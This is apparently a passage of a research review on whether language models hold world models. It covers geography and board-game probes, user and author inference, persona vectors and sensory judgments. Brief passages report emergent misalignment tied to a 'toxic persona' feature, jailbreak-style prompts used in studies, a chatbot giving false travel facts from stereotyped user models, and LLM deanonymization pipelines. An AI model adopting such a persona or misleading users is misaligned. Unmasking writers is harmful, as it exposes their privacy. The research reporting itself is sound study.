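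One of Barenholtz's own checks found more geographic information in Llama-2 than an ordinary probe detects. Differences between countries account for nearly all the variation in coordinates, so an ordinary probe fits mainly those. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that predicted the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains a fair amount of geography below the level of countries, and GloVe does not explain most of it. The unexplained part might still come from word associations that GloVe is too crude to capture.

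Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and every method did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a hard test, because a probe fitted without any American places has no labels connecting the model's representation of the Americas to degrees of longitude. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, which a linear probe can't reproduce even if the model represents the globe perfectly. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against a map, although success would have been strong evidence for one. With blocks of several centuries held out, Llama-2 scored 0.19 on year of death and GloVe scored −0.11, a small advantage for the language model.

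The largest transformer in this comparison was Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Barenholtz says the baseline should also be compared with much larger models, and concludes only that accurate probes alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. An untrained network is another useful baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovered the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a trained network with an *R*² of 0.988, but an untrained network of the same design gave about 0.5.

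### How distance gets into the counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why word counts produce maps. Let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the frequencies of two words and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which they appear near each other. Static word vectors approximately encode the quantity

log(*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

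which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would produce. Karkada and colleagues then assume that for words naming places or times, this depends only on the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between the things they name:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ · *C*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

The function *C* typically falls as the distance grows. Relative to their frequencies, January and March should then appear together about as often as June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well for months and years.

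The word vectors that follow from it consist of waves. For the *m*-th month, the two strongest components are proportional to

cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12)

which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The months therefore form a ring in calendar order, and weaker components with shorter waves add ripples to it. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. For places, the strongest components vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can recover latitude or the year from such waves because a sum of enough of them approximates a straight line.

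Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors and in the activations of large language models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to reproduce a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models. So an orderly ring or map inside a model is not evidence of elaborate reasoning, because a method that only counts pairs of words produces the same shapes.

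A further experiment complicates the idea that these maps are "only" word statistics. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia counts. The months still formed a ring in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The counts for other words contained enough information to rebuild it, because "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The researchers model this with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year:

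*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*) · (1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *t*ᵢ is the season in which word *i* is most common and *g* is largest when *t* equals *t*ᵢ. Averaged over the year, this makes the counts for any two words depend only on how far apart their seasons are. The ring therefore reflects the season itself, which influenced thousands of words that do not name it. In the terms of the earlier argument about hidden facts, even a method that counts pairs of words has recovered a latent variable.

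### Why a tracked board is stronger evidence than a fixed map

Paris is in the same place in every document, so training can attach its location to its name, and one fixed vector per name is enough to build a map. In Othello, the colour of the disc on D4 can change during a game. Averaging fixed vectors for the moves would show which squares are filled, but not the order of the moves, which largely decides who owns each disc. A network whose activations reveal the owner of nearly every disc must therefore have computed something from the whole sequence.

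The intervention on the board was also more demanding. When researchers changed one square, the network's later layers computed which moves had become legal. The equivalent test for a city would move Paris to Cairo's position and check whether the model's answers about Paris's climate, time zone and distance to Berlin change. If all three changed together, the model would be using a shared representation of location, which word vectors alone cannot do.

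Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to such a test with DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, two language models much smaller than the largest Llama-2. They found that changing the models' representations of location affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geographic knowledge. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), pushing a city's activations away from its correct location made answers about its country worse, but pushing them towards it helped little. Worse answers are less informative than better ones would be, because many kinds of disturbance can make a network perform worse. The experiment supports the claim that these models use something related to location, but it falls well short of the precise edits in Othello.

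### Combining facts in new ways

A map would also let a model answer questions whose answers it never encountered. A contributor to the forum discussion *What evidence is there of LLM’s containing world models?* gives the example of naming the country south of Chad. A model that memorised such answers would need a separate entry for each question. About 195 countries form almost 19,000 pairs, while a map of them needs only 390 coordinates. Another participant replied that this explains why a model might develop a map but doesn't show whether any particular model uses one.

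In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers tested whether language models could combine scattered facts about an unfamiliar place. They gave made-up names to the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, then fine-tuned models on about 5,000 statements per place, each giving its distance or direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the models could not just adopt the location of a close neighbour. For distant cities, the models' estimates were off by 283 km on average. When asked for the country, city and local food, none of which appeared in the new training text, the models could infer them from the distances.

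This is hard to explain by fixed associations with the made-up name, because the name had never appeared near French words or French food. The statements did contain an unintended clue. The researchers excluded cities within 2,000 km, so the list for Paris lacked most of western Europe, and a model might have learned something from the missing cities. The models also did worse on distances below 2,000 km, which a consistent map should have supplied. But they had trained only on longer distances, and the researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing numbers outside that range. The result shows that the model connects distances with other facts about a city, but not whether it does so through coordinates.

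### Objects in described scenes

Scenes are closer to Othello because the same objects can stand in different relations from one text to the next. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, represents descriptions of where one object is relative to another. The descriptions used 61 everyday objects and six relations, such as "above" and "behind". The researchers isolated a three-dimensional space in the model's activations where the relations corresponded to directions.

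For the intervention, they added one of these directions to the residual stream at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of trials overall, but the edits did not work equally well along all three dimensions. The answer matched in all 100 trials for "above" but in only 5% for "behind".

Two features of the design weaken the conclusion that the model keeps an internal scene. The descriptions state the relation outright, so a probe might only detect that the text contains the word "above". The researchers also made their edit just before the answer and asked about the relation they had added, so the edit might have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal scene. A better test would describe a lamp above a table and the table above a rug, edit the model's representation to put the lamp below the rug, and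 ask about the lamp and the table. A model with a consistent scene should answer that the lamp is below the table, even though the edit didn't directly change that relation.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer to this standard, with tasks that require the model to track a changing position. The researchers inserted activations representing a different spatial state into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another post-trained model, while it processed the task. The output shifted towards the path that would follow from the inserted state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the last layers, which suggests that the edit changed something later computation depended on and did not just insert an answer. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on path-following tasks, while removing unrelated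 features had almost no effect.

Static word vectors can't explain these results, because the words in the text no longer determine the output once the researchers change the state. However, the researchers found that the model's spatial representations were fragmented and short-lived, unlike Othello-GPT's nearly complete representation of the board. Both models had gone through post-training, so neither study shows what text prediction alone would have produced.

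The evidence from mathematics is similarly mixed. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues asked whether language models represent numbers and two-input operations, such as addition and multiplication, as mathematicians do. From a model's activations on an expression like *a* × *b*, they could often recover which numbers divide *a* and *b*. Sometimes they could also reconstruct a patch of the plane, the two-dimensional space that pairs of numbers form. But the representations tended to be local and not robust. This fits the prediction that models with limited capacity will have patchy world models. Divisibility is also a fixed property of each number, like the location of a city, so it would be useful to know how much of it static vectors contain.

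### Are the activations about the world or about text?

Even a precise and useful map might not be about the world, according to a line of argument from the philosophy of mind. The encyclopedia entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes teleosemantics as a family of theories that try to explain how a mental state can be about something. These theories appeal to the state's history. Roughly, a state represents hawks if states of that kind persisted because they carried information about hawks. For example, a bird's alarm represents a hawk because birds whose alarm tracked hawks survived more often. When a harmless pigeon sets it off, the alarm still represents a hawk, but falsely.

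*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this idea to language models. It starts from the premise that representation requires the right selection history, and argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting that condition. Training a base model keeps whatever changes make the next token in the corpus more probable, whether or not the text is true. If every document described Paris as a city in Spain, training would favour a model that put it there. The paper concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and in annotators' judgements. This doesn't rule out understanding, because on the paper's account a system can understand a subject without having states directed at the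 world.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models' internal states can meet both of teleosemantics' conditions for representation: a causal and informational link to the world, and a selection history that gives the states the function of carrying that information. The link runs indirectly through the people who wrote the text, but patterns in their writing often reflect the structure of what they described. As *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out, people often have no closer connection to the things they talk about; most of what anyone knows about Cleopatra, for example, also comes from text.

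Coelho Mollo and Millière base the selection history partly on training with human feedback, in which raters reward answers that match the facts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that the model is then connected to the world only through the raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it is no longer convincing when the test is whether language is adequate. This objection would not apply if text prediction alone could supply the right history.

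There is a good case that training on prediction alone can produce internal states that are about location. Evolution rewards birds only for leaving offspring, but their alarm is about hawks because it helped them do so by tracking hawks. Training likewise rewards a language model only for better prediction. But if a state improved predictions of weather reports, timetables and novels because it carried information about where cities are, and those locations had shaped all of those texts, then by the same standard the state is about location. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also argues that the training of language models satisfies the selection condition.

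A defender of the conference paper could answer that locations affect text only through what writers believe about them. For cities, belief and fact nearly always agree, so accurate probes cannot show which of the two a model tracks. Cases where they differ would be more informative. For example, many people think New York is further north than Rome, but Rome is slightly further north. Researchers could check whether a model's internal latitudes match the common belief or the true latitudes, which the model could infer from coordinates and other details in its training text. If they matched the true latitudes, it would be harder to argue that the model represents only what people believe.

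The contrast between statistics and a world model also weakens as the statistics become richer. Counts of word pairs can reveal the season but cannot follow a game of Othello. The full statistics of Othello move lists give the probability of every next move after every possible sequence, and these probabilities depend on the board at each step. A network that reproduces them well in games it has never encountered needs some way to work out what the board implies. What it has learned can accurately be called "statistics", but it could still be a world model in the modest sense that applies to Othello. That sense does not depend on how the network got its weights. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to every probe and intervention, even if one was trained and the other got its weights by accident. A strict teleosemantic theory, which ties representation to selection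 history, would still say that only the trained one represents anything.

In other philosophical accounts, it also matters whether the model uses its internal structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* defends the possibility that text-only models represent the world, but argues that a model must exploit the match between its activations and the world in a way that explains why it succeeds at a task. By this standard, the map in Llama-2 is still only a candidate representation, because Gurnee and Tegmark established the match far more thoroughly than the model's use of it.

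## What models represent about the authors of a text

Every document in a training corpus has an author, whose education, interests and opinions affect the wording throughout. Under the capacity rule from the experiments on mixing ratios, a domain is worth learning when *r* · *g* / *C* exceeds the value of using the same capacity for other text. For authors, the share *r* is close to 1, because a representation of the writer can improve predictions on almost any page. The saving per token, *g*, depends on the trait. A writer's profession or dialect affects many word choices, while their birth month affects hardly any, so a model should learn to infer professions long before birth months.

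Andreas also appeals to authors in replying to the worry about contradictory sources, arguing that a model can cope with them by working out who is writing. It is hard to show that a model does this, because a classifier that only counts words can recover many of a writer's traits without any model of a person. Chess is a good place to start, because researchers can measure how well someone plays and check whether changing a network's estimate of a player's skill changes its moves.

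### Skill in human chess games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games that people played on Lichess. Each network received a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying games it had memorised.

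A linear probe identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen edited its internal board to erase a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92%. Karvonen's collection of games was about 120 times larger than the set of championship Othello games. His result therefore supports the idea that the Othello network's board was less accurate because it had too little data, although it comes from a different game and most of his players were far from expert.

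In human chess games, unlike random ones, the next move depends partly on the player's skill. Chess sites measure skill with Elo ratings, which the move strings did not include. Karvonen trained a probe to separate players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The board was easiest to read at the twelfth layer and skill at the last. Based on this, Karvonen suggested that the network first works out the position and the possible moves, then uses its estimate of skill to choose among them.

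A classifier trained directly on the moves would be a more demanding baseline than an untrained network, because it might detect blunders and beginners' openings without using the network's activations. The interventions are therefore more informative. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the residual stream or subtracted it. The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

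| Network and starting position | Win rate, no change | Win rate, skill vector added | Win rate, skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector might lower the win rate by damaging the network, even though more than 98% of its moves remained legal, but damage can't explain why adding the vector improved its play. Adding it helped a little from the normal starting position and a lot after 20 random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players, which may explain the difference. The network could apparently find better moves in those positions, but it was predicting what a weak player would do.

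A network that estimates skill can predict blunders from weak players without predicting them from strong ones. This makes that kind of noise in a mixed corpus partly predictable, just as fiction becomes more predictable once a reader recognises it as fiction. Karvonen's data contained many bad moves but few if any incorrectly recorded ones, so his experiment doesn't show how corrupted transcripts would affect a network.

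### A trait that the board gives away

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin tried something similar in Othello with an invented trait. Each of five million computer-generated games had a "player type" that favoured one of the four corners. The player made the legal move ranked highest for that corner 80% of the time, and otherwise chose a legal move at random. A transformer with the same design as Othello-GPT learned to predict these games, and a probe on its activations identified the player type with 99% accuracy.

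That figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the network represents player type. A probe reached 93% on the activations of a network trained on ordinary random games, which had no reason to represent player type. Discs accumulate in the corner a player favours, so a probe can infer the type from any good representation of the board.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a baseline of this kind. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already allows, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

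(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If 93% is the floor for the Othello types, the probe recovers at least 6/7 of the gap between floor and ceiling, because the ceiling cannot be above 100%. By this measure, the network represents the player type well.

Baldwin's interventions on this representation still mostly failed. Adding the direction for a different corner sometimes changed the most probable move, but the network continued to favour moves near the original corner, and no setting switched its preference to the opposite corner. The edit also scrambled the network's representation of the board, which became accurate again over the following layers. Baldwin attributes these results to the training games, in which a player's type never changes and always matches the positions of the discs. A network trained on such games gains little by representing player type and disc positions separately.

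This trait and chess skill were both easy to read, but only skill could be changed cleanly enough to alter play as expected. Garg's measure would not reveal this difference because it covers only what a probe can read.

### Inferring an author's traits

For ordinary text, the simplest test is to ask a model about the author. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes of each writer, such as age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Llama-2 reached 51% with seven billion weights and 66% with 70 billion. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

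The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves after reading the same comments. They could also see which forums the comments came from, and they kept only labels they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about traits that can be inferred from a profile. Its accuracy on a randomly chosen trait of a randomly chosen writer would be lower.

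Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. On the labels that the researchers had found easiest, its accuracy on the attributes covered by the tool fell from 85% to 44%. A good part of the original success therefore came from plain statements of such details. The remaining correct guesses relied on indirect clues such as regional slang. The researchers also checked for memorised comments and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

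The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* avoids the problem with human labels by using essays from a dating site, whose users had stated their own gender, age and other traits. GPT-3.5-turbo, a post-trained model, received about 300 words from each writer. The baseline uses only each group's share of the site's users. The Brier score measures the error in the probabilities a model assigns, from 0 for perfect predictions to 2 for the worst.

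| Trait | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, GPT-3.5 | Brier score, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

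The model did well on gender, education and ethnicity. When the researchers excluded profiles containing words that reveal the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. It was still 80% on student essays too recent to have been in the training data.

The model identified sexual orientation correctly for 67% of the writers, whereas answering "straight" every time would have been right for 93%. At most 7% of the writers were not straight, so at least a quarter of all the writers must have been straight people whom the model labelled bisexual or gay. It seems to have relied on stereotyped cues and neglected how common each group is. Rescaling its probabilities afterwards improved the Brier score to below the baseline for both age and orientation, which suggests that the probabilities contained information about these traits but were badly overconfident.

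Style classifiers have long inferred some of the same traits from word choice and punctuation. Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat every earlier system by a clear margin on a standard test of such methods that used Twitter posts. GPT-4 could be combining more cues of the same kind, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it works differently. In both studies, the researchers also asked the model for the trait directly. A model might infer the writer's gender only when asked, and not use it when continuing or answering a text.

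### Recognising individual writers

Some models can even name the writer, an ability that users of base models call "truesight". *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-4's base model identified Gwern Branwen, the essayist who doubted that skilled play preserves a world model, with 92% confidence from a 300-word comment. In the comments on that post, Branwen says he repeated this by pasting in a new comment of his own, followed by a date and the word "Author".

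These anecdotes concern unusually prolific writers, but they are relevant because they involve a base model, and the prompt resembled an ordinary web page more than a question. The comments were new, so the model could not have memorised them, but it had probably learned much of Branwen's earlier writing and could have linked his topics and habits directly to his name. Recognising a well-represented author in this way does not require a general ability to model unfamiliar people. Models' explanations for such guesses are also unreliable. In an example Branwen discusses, ChatGPT correctly named the blogger Scott Alexander as the writer of a recent Reddit comment but gave a username that does not exist.

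*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) distinguishes authorship attribution, which picks the most likely author from a set of candidates, from author profiling, which infers the author's traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on people who are mostly not well known. In one experiment, they split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two. A language model summarised each part, a search over the summaries found likely matches among 10,000 candidates, and a model then compared the best matches.

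The search placed the right person among the top 15 for about 80% of users. When the researchers tuned the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it identified about a third of the users. In another experiment, which linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, it matched 45.1% of the accounts at the same precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

The older method adapted an attack designed for film ratings, so the comparison does not show how much better language models are than good style classifiers. Lermen and colleagues also say that their system relies on what people write about as well as how they write. Details such as employers, cities and hobbies can identify a person without any analysis of style. Hacker News and Reddit posts are probably in most training corpora, but letting the model reason for longer improved the results, which memorisation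 alone would not explain.

This is weaker evidence about internal models than it may seem, because the system described each person in words and compared the descriptions explicitly. The result shows how much a text reveals about its author and how well a language model can extract that information, but a system could do this without representing the author when it is only predicting the next word.

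### The author, the user and the character

Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's letter into a chatbot and asks for a reply in the voice of a pirate. The landlord is the author of the text the model reads, the tenant is the user, and the pirate is the character the model writes as. A good reply depends on facts about all three, such as how angry the landlord is, how much the tenant knows about housing law, and how pirates talk.

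A base model has less need to distinguish the author it is reading from the character it is writing as, because it usually continues a text as the same author would. Dialogue and quotations are exceptions. *Language Models Model Us* suggests that post-training then gives the user and the assistant special roles. A chatbot could fill these roles using what it has already learned about authors, or it could learn something separate.

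The studies of Reddit comments and dating profiles therefore provide little evidence about how a chatbot represents its user. Similarly, finding a vector that makes a chatbot rude doesn't tell us much about whether it can detect rudeness in a letter. Researchers have looked separately for models' internal representations of the user and of the character.

### A chatbot's representation of its user

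In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat, a post-trained model with 13 billion weights. Few real conversations are labeled with these attributes, so the researchers, several of whom had worked on the original Othello study, had language models play users of each kind. After each conversation, the researchers added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained a linear probe on the activations at its last word. The best probe for each attribute was right 94% to 98% of the time.

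Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which the researchers took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the wording. But the wording could still account for much of the probes' success. Garg compared four well-known probing results, including one on users' demographics, with a baseline computed from the text alone, and concluded that some of the claims hold while the text largely explains others. The conversations in this study probably contained strong verbal cues, so high accuracy on them cannot establish that the model represents its user. The instruction for imaginary male users, for example, included the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender".

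The interventions are harder to dismiss, because the answer changes while the text stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence, and pushed the activations along the probes' directions towards one kind of user or its opposite. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then judged which of the two answers fitted which kind of user, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right for 93% of the questions on gender, 97% on socioeconomic status, and all of those on age and education.

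A single direction thus changed the answers to many questions, as one would expect if the model used one representation of the user across tasks. The first set of probes was slightly more accurate, but its directions worked less well, with success rates of 80% to 93%. The representation the model forms when a prompt asks about the user apparently differs somewhat from the one that guides its answers.

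In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used real conversations together with prompts designed to get around safety training. After each conversation, the model answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. The researchers used these answers as labels for the model's beliefs, whether or not they were true.

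They then trained two matrices, *A* and *B*, to carry those beliefs from one copy of the model to another. The first copy read the conversation, and *A* compressed its activations *h* into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The second copy received only the question, and *B* added the compressed information to its activations *h*₂:

*v* = *Ah*

*h*₂′ = *h*₂ + *Bv*

Training adjusted *A* and *B* until the second copy answered as the model would have after reading the conversation. The second copy never received the conversation, so all its information about the user came through those 128 numbers.

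Changing *v* then changed how the model answered questions about the user. In Llama, the edits changed 78% of the answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for the same technique applied to the raw activations and 13% for a random vector of the same size. In Qwen, the random vector changed 27% of the answers, and the edits to *v* changed about twice as many. The edits were not very selective. In Llama, editing one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so the model may not separate traits like income and education any better than Baldwin's network separated player type and board.

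The researchers had trained *B* to control answers to this kind of question, so success there is not surprising. The results on other tasks are more informative. The same edits changed the film a model recommended and the protagonist of a story it wrote. Holmov and colleagues also changed whether the model refused a harmful request by changing the user's inferred intent, while the request's wording stayed the same. Together these results are good evidence that the three models have a representation of the user that affects several kinds of output.

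Probes can also score misleadingly well on artificial data. Holmov and colleagues trained another set of probes, as earlier work had, on prompts that announced the user's traits through explicit cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on prompts of the same kind but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72, so those conversations did contain the necessary information. Either the models represent an announced trait differently from an inferred one, or the probes trained on explicit cues had learned to detect the cues rather than the traits.

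### Stereotypes in the user model

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes with 19 people, who used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). With so few participants, most of them highly educated, the size of this gap is very uncertain.

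In one case, the dashboard identified a man as a woman, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The researchers repeatedly saw the probes misidentify users in ways that matched how the chatbot treated them. A probe that only detected users' true traits from the text would not make the same errors as the chatbot, so these cases suggest that the probes detected information that the model used.

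A model that predicts text from group averages will apply them to people they don't fit. Predicting what a typical member of a group would write lowers the loss on a corpus even if the prediction is wrong for many individuals. In a chatbot, this can produce false statements. When Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. It also shortened a participant's ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

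The researchers also planned a non-binary category for gender, but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes did not distinguish gender identity from sexual orientation. The language models that wrote those conversations had evidently learned a stereotype. A world model in this report's sense can therefore be causal and useful but still represent some people inaccurately.

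### The character the model writes as

Researchers describe a chatbot's own apparent personality with persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automatic procedure collects activations that show the trait and activations that do not, and the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

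*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without the trait)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor how far the activations point along *v*, for example to notice when further training has changed a model's character. *Neural Transparency* (2025) notes that the method needs less data than the probes used to read a user's demographics and doesn't require training a classifier.

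This is the same arithmetic that Karvonen used for chess skill, but the averages come from text written in character. A persona vector therefore shows that a trait of the output has a direction the model responds to. A later study extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found that adding vectors together combined their traits. The model may be composing a character from separate traits, or each vector may be shifting the style of the text with no representation of a person behind it.

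OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers better evidence of something like a character. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features by how strongly they pushed the original model towards misaligned behaviour.

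The researchers named the highest-ranked feature the "toxic persona". Among the model's training documents, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and among prompts designed to get around safety training, to those that tried to give the assistant a different character. They conclude that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

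The feature was active when the model read the words of certain characters, and switching it on made the model write as such a character would. This combination is hard to explain by style alone. It connects the people a model reads about with the character it adopts, which neither the user probes nor the persona vectors do. Still, the most strongly activating documents are only part of what a feature responds to, and a feature for hostile speech in general would respond to many of the same quotations. Researchers could test whether the feature stays active when such a character speaks politely, which would mean it tracks the character rather than the tone.

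A similar experiment could test whether a model represents authors and users in the same way. Researchers could find the direction along which a base model represents an essay writer's education, using polished and careless essays by the same people to rule out surface style. They could then add that direction to the post-trained model's activations while it reads a user's question, and check whether its explanations become more technical. If they did, the chatbot would be applying to its user something it learned from predicting text by millions of authors. If only directions found in chat data worked, the chatbot's representation of its user would more likely be a product of post-training, and results from chatbots would be weak evidence of what models learn about writers from mixed text.

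## What models represent about human bodies

Writers differ in skill, education and opinions, but nearly all of them have the same kind of body, and they rely on it constantly without describing it. Suppose a man in a story is carrying a large box with both arms when his phone rings. Readers expect him to put the box down or let the phone ring, because they know without being told that he has no free hand. Similarly, anyone can test whether their right hand can touch their right elbow, so few people have a reason to write down the answer.

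This makes bodies a hard case for models trained on text. According to one objection to world models, text-only models will be vague about whatever nobody writes down. If so, they should be vague about bodies, and training on images should help. But images would help only up to a point, because a photograph can show a bruise but not an ache. More generally, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) points out that data from inside the body differ fundamentally from data about the outside world.

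A model could represent some things about bodies and not others. Anatomy and what a body can do, such as which way a knee bends, hardly change between texts, so a model might learn much of this through fixed associations between words, as it does the location of Paris. Posture and position change from sentence to sentence, so a model would have to track them, as Othello-GPT tracks the board. How things look, sound and feel is harder to represent because it depends on human senses as well as on the things themselves. Bodily sensations such as pain, hunger and fatigue are harder still, because other people can learn about them only from what someone says or does.

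### Colours, sounds and tastes

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether the similarities between colour words in text-only models match the similarities people see between colours. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA's representations of 18 common colour words with a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They ranked all pairs of words by similarity in the model and in the colour space, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. With the words in ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17.

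Scores were much higher in a second test, in which Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to 330 colour samples that people had named. After they subtracted the same map's score on shuffled colours, it explained up to 76% of the variation for BERT and up to 78% for ELECTRA, compared with 72% for FastText. However, the researchers represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it. A sample that half the people called "green" and half called "blue" lies midway between those two vectors, whatever the vectors are. Even arbitrary vectors for the 18 words might do well on this test, which would explain why the baselines came so close. Text does carry some of the structure of colour, but these models captured only slightly more of it than word statistics do.

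Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) covered more senses in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli and three examples of human ratings, then asked how similar the stimuli were on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and 0.57 for spoken consonants. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were 0.89 for loudness, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin.

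The high scores may partly reflect how easily some stimuli can be expressed as numbers. The models received colours as hex codes, which state the amounts of red, green and blue, so they could estimate similarity from the digits. They could not do this for flavours or instruments. The lower score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.46.

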